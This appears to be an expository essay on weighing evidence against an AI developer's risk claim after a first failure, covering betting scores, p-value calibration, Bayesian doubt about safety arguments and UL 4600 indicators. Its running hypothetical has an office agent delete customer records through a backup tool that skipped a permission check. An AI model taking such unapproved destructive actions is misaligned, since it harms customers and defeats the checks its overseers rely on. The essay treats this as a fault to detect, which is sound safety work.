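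The developer claimed a maximum rate, so the bet must also be valid for an agent that is safer than claimed. If the true rate is *L*, the expected multiplier is *Lr* + (1 − *L*)*g*. This increases with *L*, because *r* is larger than *g*, and equals 1 when *L* = *L*₀. At any lower rate it is below 1, so Skeptic loses money on average (the capital is a supermartingale) and Ville's inequality still holds. The rate can change from session to session, provided it never exceeds *L*₀.

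Sessions don't have to be fully independent either. The bets remain fair or unfavourable to Skeptic as long as the next session's chance of failing is at most *L*₀, whatever has happened so far. A bad update breaks this condition, because one failure then makes others likely. Twenty failures in one afternoon would multiply Skeptic's capital by 10^20 at *r* = 10. If the developer's claim covered every session, it was false that afternoon and the score is justified. If the developer meant only a long-run average, Skeptic could place one bet a day on whether *any* session fails, so that a burst of failures counts once.

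### What the first failure pays

Skeptic doesn't know the true failure rate, and a bet designed for the wrong one can do badly. The usual remedy is to divide the stake. Suppose Skeptic bets a third of a unit on each of three failure rates, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the claimed rate. Each third grows or shrinks by its own formula, and Skeptic's total is the average of the three returns per unit staked. An average of e-values is also an e-value, so the guarantees still hold. The table gives Skeptic's capital immediately after the first failure, per unit staked.

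| First failure at session | *r* = 10 | *r* = 100 | *r* = 1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 368 | 156 |
| 5 million | 6.4 | 0.7 | almost 0 | 2.4 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.0004 |

On Shafer's 2020 scale, a failure at 100,000 sessions is about as conclusive as evidence gets. A failure at 5 million sessions doesn't yet merit attention, although it just met the 5% cutoff in the significance test.

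Safe use reduces Skeptic's capital because Skeptic keeps buying tickets that don't pay, and the tickets cost more the more dangerous Skeptic suspects the agent is. The third staked on *r* = 1,000 loses 63% of its value in the first 100,000 sessions without a failure. Skeptic's total capital just before the first failure would be 0.76 units at 100,000 sessions, 0.21 at 5 million and 0.00004 at 100 million, where even a tenfold gain would raise it to only 0.0004.

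An agent that failed once per 100,000 sessions would almost never complete 5 million without a failure, so a Skeptic who bet on that rate should be broke after 5 million sessions with no failures.

The loss of capital does not prove that the claim is true, though. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, point out that a Skeptic who never bets will never make money, however bad the forecasts are. Here, Skeptic bet only on rates at least ten times the limit. If the agent fails at twice the limit, a first failure at 100 million sessions is unremarkable, and a bet with *r* = 2 would still have 0.74 units at that point. Skeptic could have included this bet by dividing the stake four ways. The score for a failure at 100,000 sessions would then drop from 156 to 118, a fairly small reduction for covering a rate that the other three bets miss.

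### One bet on an early failure

Suppose another Skeptic stakes the whole unit on "a failure within the first 100,000 sessions". Like Shafer's score for the same event, the bet returns about 1,000 units if it wins and nothing if it loses. The winning return is over six times what the divided stake earns.

An agent that fails once per million sessions, a hundred times the claimed limit, has only a 9.5% chance of failing that early. Nine times out of ten, this Skeptic would go bankrupt before the first failure and could not profit from that failure or any later one. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it, because capital can't recover once it reaches zero.

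The single bet makes sense if the test will end at session 100,000. A regulator who must approve or refuse a wider release at that point has no use for capital afterwards. For an agent that will run indefinitely, the divided stake is much better.

### Why a p-value of 0.001 is not a score of 1,000

A first failure at 100,000 sessions has a p-value of 0.001, but only a Skeptic who had named that cutoff beforehand could have won 1,000 units by betting against the claim. Shafer says in *Testing by betting* that anyone who claims 1/*p* as winnings is pretending to have known the outcome in advance.

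To have any chance of collecting 1/*p* honestly, Skeptic would have to place a separate bet at every possible cutoff, such as the first 10,000 sessions, the first 100,000 and the first million. One unit can't pay for them all. If the claim is exactly true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a bet that paid 1/*p* would have an infinite expected payoff, and nobody would sell it for one unit.

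A function that shrinks p-values into legitimate e-values is called a calibrator. Chugg and colleagues describe a family of them that includes

*E* = 1/(2√*p*),

whose average over the range from 0 to 1 is exactly 1. It turns a p-value of 0.001 into a score of about 16. Shafer prefers 1/√*p* − 1, because it is easy to remember, and gets about 31. He admits that the choice is arbitrary. Either way, what looked like odds of 1,000 to 1 has become a good deal less impressive.

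| First failure at session | P-value | Calibrated score, 1/(2√*p*) | Divided stake | Single bet on the first 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 16 | 156 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 million | 0.049 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 100 million | 0.63 | 0.6 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The divided stake does far better than the calibrator for early failures because Skeptic designed it for failure rates. A calibrator has to work for any p-value from any problem, and Clerico (2026) notes that this generality reduces power, the ability to detect a false claim. Converting a score *E* to a p-value is easy, since 1/*E* is always a valid p-value by Markov's inequality. The score of 156 becomes a p-value of 0.006, which is weaker evidence than the 0.001 that the ordinary test gives for the same failure.

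### Watching continuously and changing plans

Developers monitor their systems continually, so a safety test has to remain valid when results are checked repeatedly. Ordinary significance tests often don't. Ramdas and colleagues recall a well-known experiment on "power posing", the idea that a confident posture has benefits. The researchers tested about 25 people, then 10, then 7, then 5, checking the result as they went, and the lead author later disavowed the finding. Someone who keeps collecting data and repeating a 5% test can eventually reject a true hypothesis. Betting avoids this problem because, if the hypothesis is true, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the capital will ever reach a given level, however often someone checks.

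This gains nothing for the first failure alone, because the p-value depends only on the session in which that failure came, and the developer can watch as closely as it likes without distorting it. The gain comes with later failures. Suppose the agent fails at 5 million sessions, again at 10 million and again at 15 million. The divided stake is worth 2.4 units after the first failure, 14 after the second and 87 after the third. Skeptic didn't have to decide in advance how many failures to wait for. A significance test that stopped at the first failure gives no result for the other two unless somebody wrote a rule beforehand for combining them.

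Shafer distinguishes *optional stopping*, which means ending a planned test early, from *optional continuation*, which means deciding after seeing some results whether and how to collect more data. The new data may come from an experiment that nobody had thought of at the start. Optional continuation is harder to reconcile with p-values. Chugg and colleagues imagine a trial with 50 patients and a p-value of 0.1. The researchers' boss hears that the result is promising and offers to pay for 30 more patients, then learns the p-value and withdraws the offer. The trial has ended as planned, but the p-value is no longer valid, because a different result would have led to a larger trial. A betting score doesn't depend on what the boss might have done.

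After the first failure, the developer of the office agent will probably patch it and may publish a new risk claim for the patched version. Auditors may also devise a new test based on what went wrong. In Shafer's game, Skeptic can carry the capital through these changes, as long as the developer states new odds before each new set of bets. If Skeptic has 2.4 units after the old version's failure and then multiplies them by 10 betting against the new version, the score is 24. That score counts against the developer's claims taken together, but doesn't show which version's claim was wrong. An updated agent may well be a different experiment, as Galvan's version of Cournot's principle seemed to require, but the developer can still be the forecaster for both versions.

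Forecaster doesn't need a complete probability model either. Shafer's example is a weather forecaster who decides each morning, on a whim, whether to predict rain or temperature. Skeptic can bet on whatever the forecaster announces that day. Wang (2026) proposes a method of this kind for checking banks' forecasts of their own risks, which accumulates evidence instead of using tests with a fixed deadline. Few AI developers could write down a joint probability distribution for everything that might happen during a deployment, but Skeptic can bet against a developer who has published only a maximum failure rate.

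If Skeptic keeps betting after a single early failure, a long run without further failures can wipe out the capital gained from it, which is awkward. The capital depends on the number of failures and the number of sessions, but not on when the failures occurred. Suppose the agent fails at session 100,000, taking Skeptic to 156 units, and then runs without another failure until session 100 million. If Skeptic keeps betting in the same way, the capital falls to 0.0004, the same as if the only failure had come at the very end.

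This is partly fair, since one failure in 100 million sessions is what the developer said to expect. But if the developer repaired the agent after the failure, the later safe sessions belong to the repaired version and don't support the claim about the original. A Skeptic who stopped betting at the failure, or set the winnings aside, still has 156 units. One who kept betting can't report the old peak as a score but can convert it into a lower one. By Ville's inequality, 1 divided by the peak is a valid p-value, here 0.006, which the calibrator turns into a score of about 6. Skeptic should therefore say beforehand whether betting will stop at the first failure.

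### The price in power

Being free to look at any time means that Skeptic needs stronger evidence to reject the developer's claim. The significance test with a 5% cutoff rejects it if the first failure comes within 5.1 million sessions. To run the same 5% risk of rejecting a true claim, Skeptic would reject when the capital reaches 20. With the divided stake, a first failure is enough only if it comes within about 700,000 sessions. If it comes later, Skeptic has to wait for a second failure, which must come within about 7.2 million sessions.

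Both methods would almost certainly catch an agent that fails once per million sessions, but about half the time Skeptic would need a second failure. The two views differ on whether one failure is enough when it occurs between 700,000 and 5.1 million sessions.

Long and van Zwet, of Leiden University Medical Centre, used data from more than 20,000 randomized trials to simulate what would have happened if the researchers had used e-values instead of ordinary p-values. To have the same chance of a significant result, the researchers would have had to plan for about 1.8 times as many patients. Because many trials could have stopped early, they would have needed about 1.5 times as many on average. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) likewise finds that continuous testing reduces power, though not necessarily by much.

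Collecting more data does more harm when the data are failures. In the office agent's case, waiting for stronger evidence may mean that a second customer loses their records, and for a worse harm, waiting could be intolerable. Defenders of betting have two replies. First, Skeptic can recover the lost power by giving up the freedom it gained in exchange. A stake placed entirely on "a failure within the first 5.1 million sessions" pays 20 units if the failure comes, which makes the bet equivalent to the 5% significance test. Second, the developer can halt the agent before the claim is discredited. A score of 5 could be reason enough to stop while investigators look at what happened.

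### The choice of bet

A more basic complaint is that the score depends on how Skeptic chose to bet. For the same failure at 100,000 sessions, a Skeptic who bet only on *r* = 10 has 9.9 units, one who bet only on *r* = 1,000 has 368, and one who staked everything on an early failure has 1,000. If the score is supposed to measure the evidence, it seems odd that it should vary a hundredfold when the agent did the same thing in each case.

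Chugg and colleagues concede that most problems have no single correct e-value. They reply that the alternatives are not much better, since p-values depend on the choice of test statistic and Bayesian measures on the choice of prior. This is a fair answer to anyone who wanted a measure that requires no choices, but it is less reassuring to a regulator, because a developer that picks its own Skeptic could pick one that bets too timidly.

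Dividing the stake limits the loss from betting on the wrong rate. Skeptic's total is always at least a third of what the best of the three bets would have earned with the whole stake. At 100,000 sessions the best bet earns 368, so the divided stake must earn at least a third of that, or about 123. Adding more rates protects against more possibilities but leaves a smaller stake on each.

Regulators can also check in advance whether a bet is serious. Shafer defines the *implied target* of a bet as the score that Skeptic could reasonably hope for if the suspicion behind it were right, calculated as the exponential of the expected logarithm of the score. Over a million sessions, the target for *r* = 100 is about 37, so a pilot of that size could reveal an agent a hundred times as dangerous as claimed. For *r* = 10 the target is only 1.15, so regulators would learn almost nothing from a developer's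 report that a hostile bettor failed to profit from a tenfold excess in a million sessions.

Skeptic doesn't have to believe in any of the suspected rates, because winning a bet on one is evidence against the developer's claim but not evidence for that rate. Chugg and colleagues give the example of testing whether a string of bits is random by compressing it with a zip program. If the file shrinks a lot, the bits were not random, though this doesn't suggest that a zip program produced them. The number of bits saved is the logarithm of an e-value. In the same way, Skeptic can profit from betting on one failure per million sessions when the real problem is a fault that appears only on the last day of the month.

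Dividing the stake over several rates uses the same arithmetic as assigning them prior probabilities. The score of 156 is also the Bayes factor, the number by which a Bayesian who gave the three higher rates equal weight would multiply the odds against the claimed rate of 1 in 100 million. The methods differ when the claim covers a range of rates. A Bayesian must then also spread prior probability over the rates below the limit, while Skeptic only needs bets that would not be profitable on average at any of those rates. Skeptic reports 156 as the result of a bet, whereas working out how probable the claim is after the failure also requires a judgment of how probable it was before.

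## The view that a failure must be weighed against the chance that the argument was wrong

On this view, either the safety argument was sound and something very improbable happened, or the argument contained a mistake and the failure was more probable than the developer said. A Bayesian assigns a probability to such a mistake before deployment and revises it after a failure. Significance tests and bets don't use that probability, so they can't show how likely the safety claim is to be true after the failure.

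### What a very small number leaves out

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that when a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion, a reader shouldn't simply adopt that number, because it is the probability of the catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. No argument can fully allow for the chance that it is itself mistaken, since that would take a further argument, which could be mistaken too.

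Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose the reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe follows. The two terms are then

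- sound argument: 10^−9 × 0.999, or about one in a billion;
- flawed argument: 10^−3 × 10^−3, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and the second term makes up about 99.9% of it. That share is also the probability that the argument was flawed if the catastrophe happens, so a reader who had put that probability at 0.1% would raise it to about 99.9%.

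This conclusion doesn't depend on Cournot's principle. The reader can accept that one-in-a-billion events happen and still think this probably wasn't one. If the catastrophe were impossible according to the report, P(X | A) would be zero and the whole total would come from the possibility of a flaw, so the catastrophe would prove the argument wrong.

Even if the reported risk were one in a trillion, the reader's total would still be about one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. To lower the total, the developer has to make the argument more reliable or limit the damage if it is wrong.

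Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument can, in general, lower an estimate as easily as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. They also accept that nobody can remove the doubt completely. A second, independent argument can reduce it, though. For example, physicists who assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes argued that any such black holes would decay at once. In case that was wrong, they also argued that black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

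### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate how likely an argument is to be flawed, Ord and colleagues divide it into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model says which bodies matter and where they are, and the calculations turn the model into a probability. The theory and model don't have to be exactly true, only adequate, meaning accurate enough for the prediction in hand. If calculation errors are independent of the rest, then

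P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculations correct).

Theories, models and calculations have each gone wrong in well-known cases. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a contribution from lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

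For the office agent, the theory might be that an AI system that behaves well in testing also behaves well in use. The model might be that sessions fail independently at a constant rate. If an auditor gives the theory a 99% chance of being adequate, the model a 95% chance, and the arithmetic a 99.9% chance of being right, the argument has about a 6% chance of being flawed.

Long arguments have more places for errors. One safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of a particular disaster below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, more than a million times the stated bound. The argument did contain an error, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even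 though nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. The flaw was a reason to withdraw the argument, but their corrected estimate, below one in a trillion per year, gave no reason to expect a disaster.

### An early failure and a late one

Suppose an auditor gives a 1% probability to the developer's argument being flawed in such a way that the office agent really fails once per 100,000 sessions, a thousand times the claimed limit. The other 99% goes to a failure rate exactly at the limit, 1 in 100 million. Before the agent has run at all, the auditor's estimate of the chance that a session fails is already

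0.99 × 10^−8 + 0.01 × 10^−5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^−7,

or eleven times the limit.

The agent first fails in session 100,000. The 99,999 sessions without a failure reduce the probability of a flaw from 1% to 0.37%, and the failure then raises it to 79%. Together they give a Bayes factor of about 368, which multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 99 to give about 3.7 to 1.

| First failure at session | Bayes factor in favour of the flaw | Probability of the flaw afterwards |
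|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 368 | 79% |
| 231,000 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| 100 million | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A first failure at 1 million sessions leaves this auditor more confident in the claim than before release, even though its p-value is 0.01, which most statisticians would call significant. The only alternative the auditor considered was an agent that fails once per 100,000 sessions, and such an agent would almost certainly have failed much earlier. The claim survives a first failure at 100 million sessions for the same reason.

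It holds only against that one alternative, not against a failure rate of, say, twice the limit. Spreading the 1% probability of a flaw over several rates is wiser. If it is split equally among 10, 100 and 1,000 times the limit, the probability of a flaw is 61% after a failure at 100,000 sessions and 13% after one at 1 million.

The 79% figure also favors the developer somewhat, because it assumes that if the argument were sound, the agent's failure rate would be exactly at the limit, when the developer claimed *at most* that rate. If a sound argument would instead mean an agent ten times safer than the limit, a failure at 100,000 sessions is less likely to be bad luck, and the probability of a flaw rises to 97%.

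Someone who accepts the 79% figure still thinks there is about a one in five chance that the claim is true. But the auditor now estimates a failure rate of about 1 in 127,000 sessions, which is far too high to support a safety case for a rate of 1 in 100 million.

### When one failure settles little

Take the whole-deployment claim, that the chance of any serious failure is 1 in 1,000. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and that a flaw would raise the chance of failure to 2%. The two terms are

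- sound argument: 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095;
- flawed argument: 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001.

If a failure happens, the probability of a flaw is 0.001/0.00195, or about 51%. Shafer's score for the same failure is 1,000, which is the ratio for a rival that makes failure certain. The Bayes factor here is only 20, because a failure would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed. If a flaw made failure 50% likely, the same failure would raise the probability of a flaw to 96%.

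Whether a single failure is decisive therefore depends partly on how bad things would be if the argument were wrong, which can't be learned from the risk claim or its p-value. Ord and colleagues consider this the hardest of the quantities to estimate. Their approach helps in one way, because anyone can hold the hypothesis that the argument is unsound somewhere without knowing what the mistake is, so a Bayesian can begin to doubt the claim before engineers explain the failure.

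An auditor who is undecided about whether the argument was flawed would put the chance of another failure at about 1.1% if the developer repeated the deployment unchanged. This is eleven times what the developer claimed. A regulator who required a chance of no more than 1 in 1,000 therefore has good reason to withdraw approval, even without knowing whether the argument was flawed.

### The most that a p-value can be worth

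Some statisticians have looked for a limit on the Bayes factor that holds for many rivals at once, so that a reader can interpret a p-value without choosing one. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, give the best-known limit. For a p-value below 1/e, or about 0.37, the Bayes factor against the hypothesis is at most

1/(−*e* *p* ln *p*).

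| P-value | Largest Bayes factor | Probability that the hypothesis is false, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | at most 71% | at most 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 8 | at most 89% | at most 7.5% |
| 0.001 | 53 | at most 98% | at most 35% |

These numbers are much less extreme than the p-values. Sellke and colleagues illustrate the gap with a simulation of drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. Among trials with a p-value very close to 0.05, at least 23% of the drugs were useless, and typically close to half were. Berger and Delampady's *Testing Precise Hypotheses* (1987) had already reported a similar gap for binomial data (counts of successes and failures).

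If the hypothesis is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the probability density is 1. If it is false, small p-values should be more common. Sellke and colleagues model this with the density *a* × *p*^(*a* − 1), where *a* lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller *a* puts more of the p-values near zero. The Bayes factor against the hypothesis is this density divided by 1. For a given *p* it is largest when *a* = −1/ln *p*, and substituting that value gives the formula. Setting *a* to 1/2 gives 1/(2√*p*), the calibrator that turned a p-value of 0.001 into a betting score of 16. A bettor has to choose *a* before seeing the p-value, whereas the bound of 53 uses the *a* that maximizes the Bayes factor once the p-value is known.

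The office agent's Bayes factor of 368 also came from a p-value of 0.001, yet it is far above the bound of 53. This doesn't contradict the bound, which has two conditions. The p-value must be continuous, with all values equally likely if the hypothesis is true. Under the rival hypothesis, p-values must also be concentrated near zero in a particular way. Among those below any cutoff, the share below half that cutoff must not fall as the cutoff gets smaller. In technical terms, the failure rate of −ln *p* must never increase under the rival hypothesis. Sellke and colleagues show that the bound then holds whatever the exact shape of the rival's density.

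An agent that fails once per 100,000 sessions doesn't meet this condition. If its first failure comes within a million sessions, there is a 99% chance that it came in the first 500,000. If the first failure comes within a thousand sessions, that chance is only about 50%, because the agent is no more dangerous in its first 500 sessions than in its next 500. The chance that the failure came in the first half falls as the cutoff shrinks, so the bound doesn't apply.

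The rival that reaches a Bayes factor of 53 would be a very odd agent, with a 37% chance of failing within 100,000 sessions and a 13.5% chance of failing within the first hundred. For rivals with a constant failure rate, the largest possible Bayes factor is about 1/(*ep*), which is 368 at *p* = 0.001, and a rate of one failure per 100,000 sessions reaches it. So 368 is the right ceiling for the office agent if its failure rate is constant. Sellke and colleagues recommend their own bound, which gives 53, mainly for cases where nobody has a definite alternative in mind. They developed it for precise hypotheses such as "this drug has no effect", not for claims that a rate is "at most" some value.

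### Taking the worst prior

Few people could honestly specify a complete prior distribution for a failure rate. Since 2011, a group of software reliability researchers, most of them from City, University of London, have developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference that doesn't require one. The assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result for the system.

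The idea came partly from the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could claim 1 in 1,000 with certainty.

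Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, asked whether such reasoning is ever justified. Suppose an assessor's doubt that the failure probability is at most *y* amounts to *x*. The worst prior puts the remaining 1 − *x* at exactly *y* and all of the doubt on a system that fails every time. The probability that the next demand fails is then at most

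*y*(1 − *x*) + *x*.

This calculation uses the formula from *Probing the Improbable* and sets the risk at 100% if the argument is flawed, which is the most pessimistic value. If a risk of 1 in 1,000 counts as safe, the assessor would need to be 99.91% confident in the argument's estimate of 1 in 10,000, far more than "fairly confident."

Failure-free operation quickly lowers the bound on the probability of failure, because it rules out the highest probabilities first. An assessor who is 99% confident that this probability is at most 1 in 2,000 must begin with a bound of about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, the bound falls to about 1 in 1,750. No amount of failure-free operation can bring it below 1 in 2,000 unless the assessor makes a further claim, for instance that the software might contain no faults.

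*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) applies the same reasoning to new systems in general. If we are 99% confident that a system's failure probability is one in a billion, and certain that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000, the probability of an accident on the next demand is at most about 1 in 100,000, and almost all of that comes from the 1% doubt. Strigini (2025) gave a similar example in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, presented at a June workshop of dependability researchers (IFIP Working Group 10.4). Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a chance of 1 in 100. A passenger on a new model would then face a risk of up to about 1 in 1,000.

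Strigini also recommends *backup claims*. Engineers often know enough to say that even if their main figure of 1 in 10 million is wrong, the risk is still below 1 in 10,000. Because the main claim is uncertain, the backup puts an upper limit on the risk in early operation, when there is little experience.

### The worst prior after a failure

Early versions of the method dealt only with failure-free records. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to records with failures, using self-driving cars as the example. For the office agent, suppose the auditor is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100 million and certain that no agent could have a rate below 1 in 10 billion. The worst prior now puts the 99% at 1 in 10 billion, since an agent that safe would be the least likely to fail. The other 1% goes to whichever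 rate above the limit best explains the failure. For a failure at session 100,000, that is 1 in 100,000, the rate the auditor named earlier.

| First failure at session | Probability that the claim is false, with one named rival | With the worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 79% | 99.7% |
| 5 million | almost 0 | 88% |
| 100 million | almost 0 | 27% |

In the last column, confidence in the claim drops from 99% to 73%, even though the claim allowed for one failure in 100 million sessions. This happens because the worst prior belongs to someone who expected the agent to be a hundred times safer than the developer claimed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that such priors don't represent the assessor's own beliefs. The assessor's beliefs are the one or two statements that limit the search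 for the worst prior. An auditor who finds the remaining 27% doubt absurd can add another statement, such as a 50% probability that the failure rate is close to the limit, if there is evidence for it.

The worst-case prior depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a claim differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. Anyone who uses one in place of the other can get an optimistic answer while believing it to be cautious. The auditor therefore has to choose between estimating confidence and estimating the expected failure rate before looking for the worst case.

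Zhao and colleagues also consider a company whose cars have driven a long way without a fatality and then cause one. The company calls this bad luck, changes nothing and asks to continue testing until it can make its old claim again. Its engineering goal was about one fatality per 9 billion miles, a hundred times better than human drivers. The extra fatality-free miles needed to restore the claim approach 9 billion as the earlier fatality-free record grows. Repairing the cars would raise different questions, because the company would then be testing something new.

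All this assumes that failures are independent. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for clustered failures and find that each additional failure still greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim. They also find cases in which a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with some failures. This can happen because isolated failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, and a perfect record lacks that evidence.

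### Where the prior comes from

The obvious complaint is that the auditor made up the 1%. It matters a good deal, too. After a first failure at 100,000 sessions, with the same rival as before, the answer could be almost anything:

| Probability of a flaw before release | After the failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 27% |
| 0.01% | 4% |

A developer who wants to keep the claim will prefer the last row. Strigini accepts the general point, writing in a message that confidence after a period of safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". Chambers (2025) quotes the message and replies to it in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

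Bayesians reply that rules without a prior contain the same judgement implicitly, in their threshold. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2016) makes that judgement explicit by comparing correct rejections with incorrect ones. For example, 10,000 developers might all make the office agent's claim. A hundred of them have flawed arguments and agents that fail once per 100,000 sessions, and the others have agents exactly at the limit. The significance test with a 5% cutoff would reject practically all of the hundred flawed claims, along with about 495 true ones, so five out of six rejections would be mistakes. Most rejections would be correct only if more than about 5% of the developers had flawed arguments.

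A regulator might still choose the 5% cutoff because wrongly rejecting a true claim does less harm than leaving a dangerous agent in use. That is reasonable, but it rests on judgements about how much harm each error does and how common flaws are, and a reader can't infer either from the cutoff alone. The same is true of a bettor's threshold of 20.

The reply shows that the other rules have priors of a sort, but it doesn't show that the auditor's 1% is right. Ord and colleagues argue that crude estimates are often good enough. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take reports at face value, the estimate in their example would be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

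A regulator can also calculate how low the prior probability of a flaw must be for the argument to remain more likely sound than flawed. After a failure at 100,000 sessions, with a Bayes factor of 368, that probability must be below about 0.27%. The developer then has to explain why its argument deserved more than 99.7% confidence before the failure. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would need retraction if every journal received the same scrutiny as the top ones, and they regard this as a lower bound on serious flaws. Past risk claims would be a closer comparison, but few developers could defend 99.7% confidence in a new argument about a new kind of system.

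For the whole-deployment example, where the Bayes factor was 20, the break-even prior is 4.8%. Reasonable people could easily put the chance of a flaw above or below that, and a single failure won't settle their disagreement.

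## The view that a failure reveals a fault to be found and repaired

Safety engineers usually respond to a failure by looking for the fault that caused it, because the same fault can cause more failures. On this view, a safety case is an argument with many steps, and a failure often shows which step was false. Finding that step requires logs and some understanding of how the system works, but not a prior probability or a cutoff.

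Suppose the office agent's safety case supports its claim about the failure rate with another claim, that a permission check blocks every deletion the customer hasn't approved. The agent first fails in session 90 million. If the failure rate were at the claimed limit of 1 in 100 million, there would be a 59% chance of a failure by then, so this failure is no real evidence that the rate is higher. But the developer finds in the logs that the agent deleted the records with a backup tool that never called the permission check. The claim about the check has been false since release, so the developer should withdraw the safety case even if the failure rate was always within the limit.

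The investigators might instead find that the customer clicked "approve" by mistake. If the safety case had estimated how often customers would do that and counted those mistakes towards the permitted rate, every step of its argument could still be true.

Some engineers also think a low total risk is not enough. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that reducing net statistical harm is only a starting point. He notes that recalls follow patterns of losses, citing a Tesla recall connected with 956 crashes and 29 deaths. In *What’s Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), he therefore requires that an acceptable system have no behaviour that would justify a recall, even if its net risk is acceptable. A fleet that killed fewer people than human drivers do would fail this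 requirement if it kept driving into parked fire engines.

### Indicators tied to claims

Developers of self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products can follow a safety standard called UL 4600 (UL, 2023). The standard requires them to attach safety performance indicators to claims in the safety case and to keep monitoring those indicators after deployment.

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a metric with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. The metric must come from measurement rather than theory, and if it doesn't meet the threshold, the claim is false. The right threshold depends on the rest of the system. A camera that misses 1% of the objects in front of it may or may not be acceptable, depending on what the other sensors catch. A developer may be interested in how smoothly a car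 corners, but that metric is a safety performance indicator only if a claim in the safety case depends on it.

The office agent's developer might choose these indicators:

| Metric | Threshold | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions that bypassed the permission check | None | The check covers every deletion |
| Approved deletions that customers reverse within an hour | 1 in 10,000 | Customers rarely approve deletions by mistake |
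| Serious failures across all customers | 1 per 100 million sessions | The rate claim |

A violation shows the developer that the safety case has a problem. Perhaps nobody thought of a reason the claim might be false, or an assumption was less true in practice than it seemed on paper.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the reasoning behind the standard. In this account, the developer must find the root cause of each violation and reassess the risk. It may then have to correct the safety case, update the system or restrict its use. For a vehicle, a restriction could mean a lower speed or, in an extreme case, grounding the whole fleet. How fast the developer must act depends on the size of the fleet and how much the risk has grown. Every violation therefore discredits a claim, but only some require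 the developer to stop the system.

Ratiu and colleagues point out that an indicator can also read true when its claim is false, and that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. UL 4600 therefore requires some indicators that give early warning, such as a count of unexpected fail-safe activations, as well as indicators that record harm after it happens.

### The incident that the budget allowed

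Koopman and Kane add a qualification. Suppose a company's safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, and one of its cars has such an incident. This doesn't necessarily invalidate the safety case, because it may be the one incident allowed. The company has to look at the history of the whole fleet to see whether the incident fits the allowed rate or is part of a trend.

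For indicators of this kind, the engineers face the same problem as the statisticians. If the fleet has driven only 5 million kilometres and this is its first incident, there is no trend to examine, and someone has to decide whether an event with a 1 in 20 chance is too improbable to accept as the one the safety case allowed for. When the threshold is zero, nobody has to make that decision, because a single deletion that bypassed the permission check falsifies the claim about the check, however many sessions came before it.

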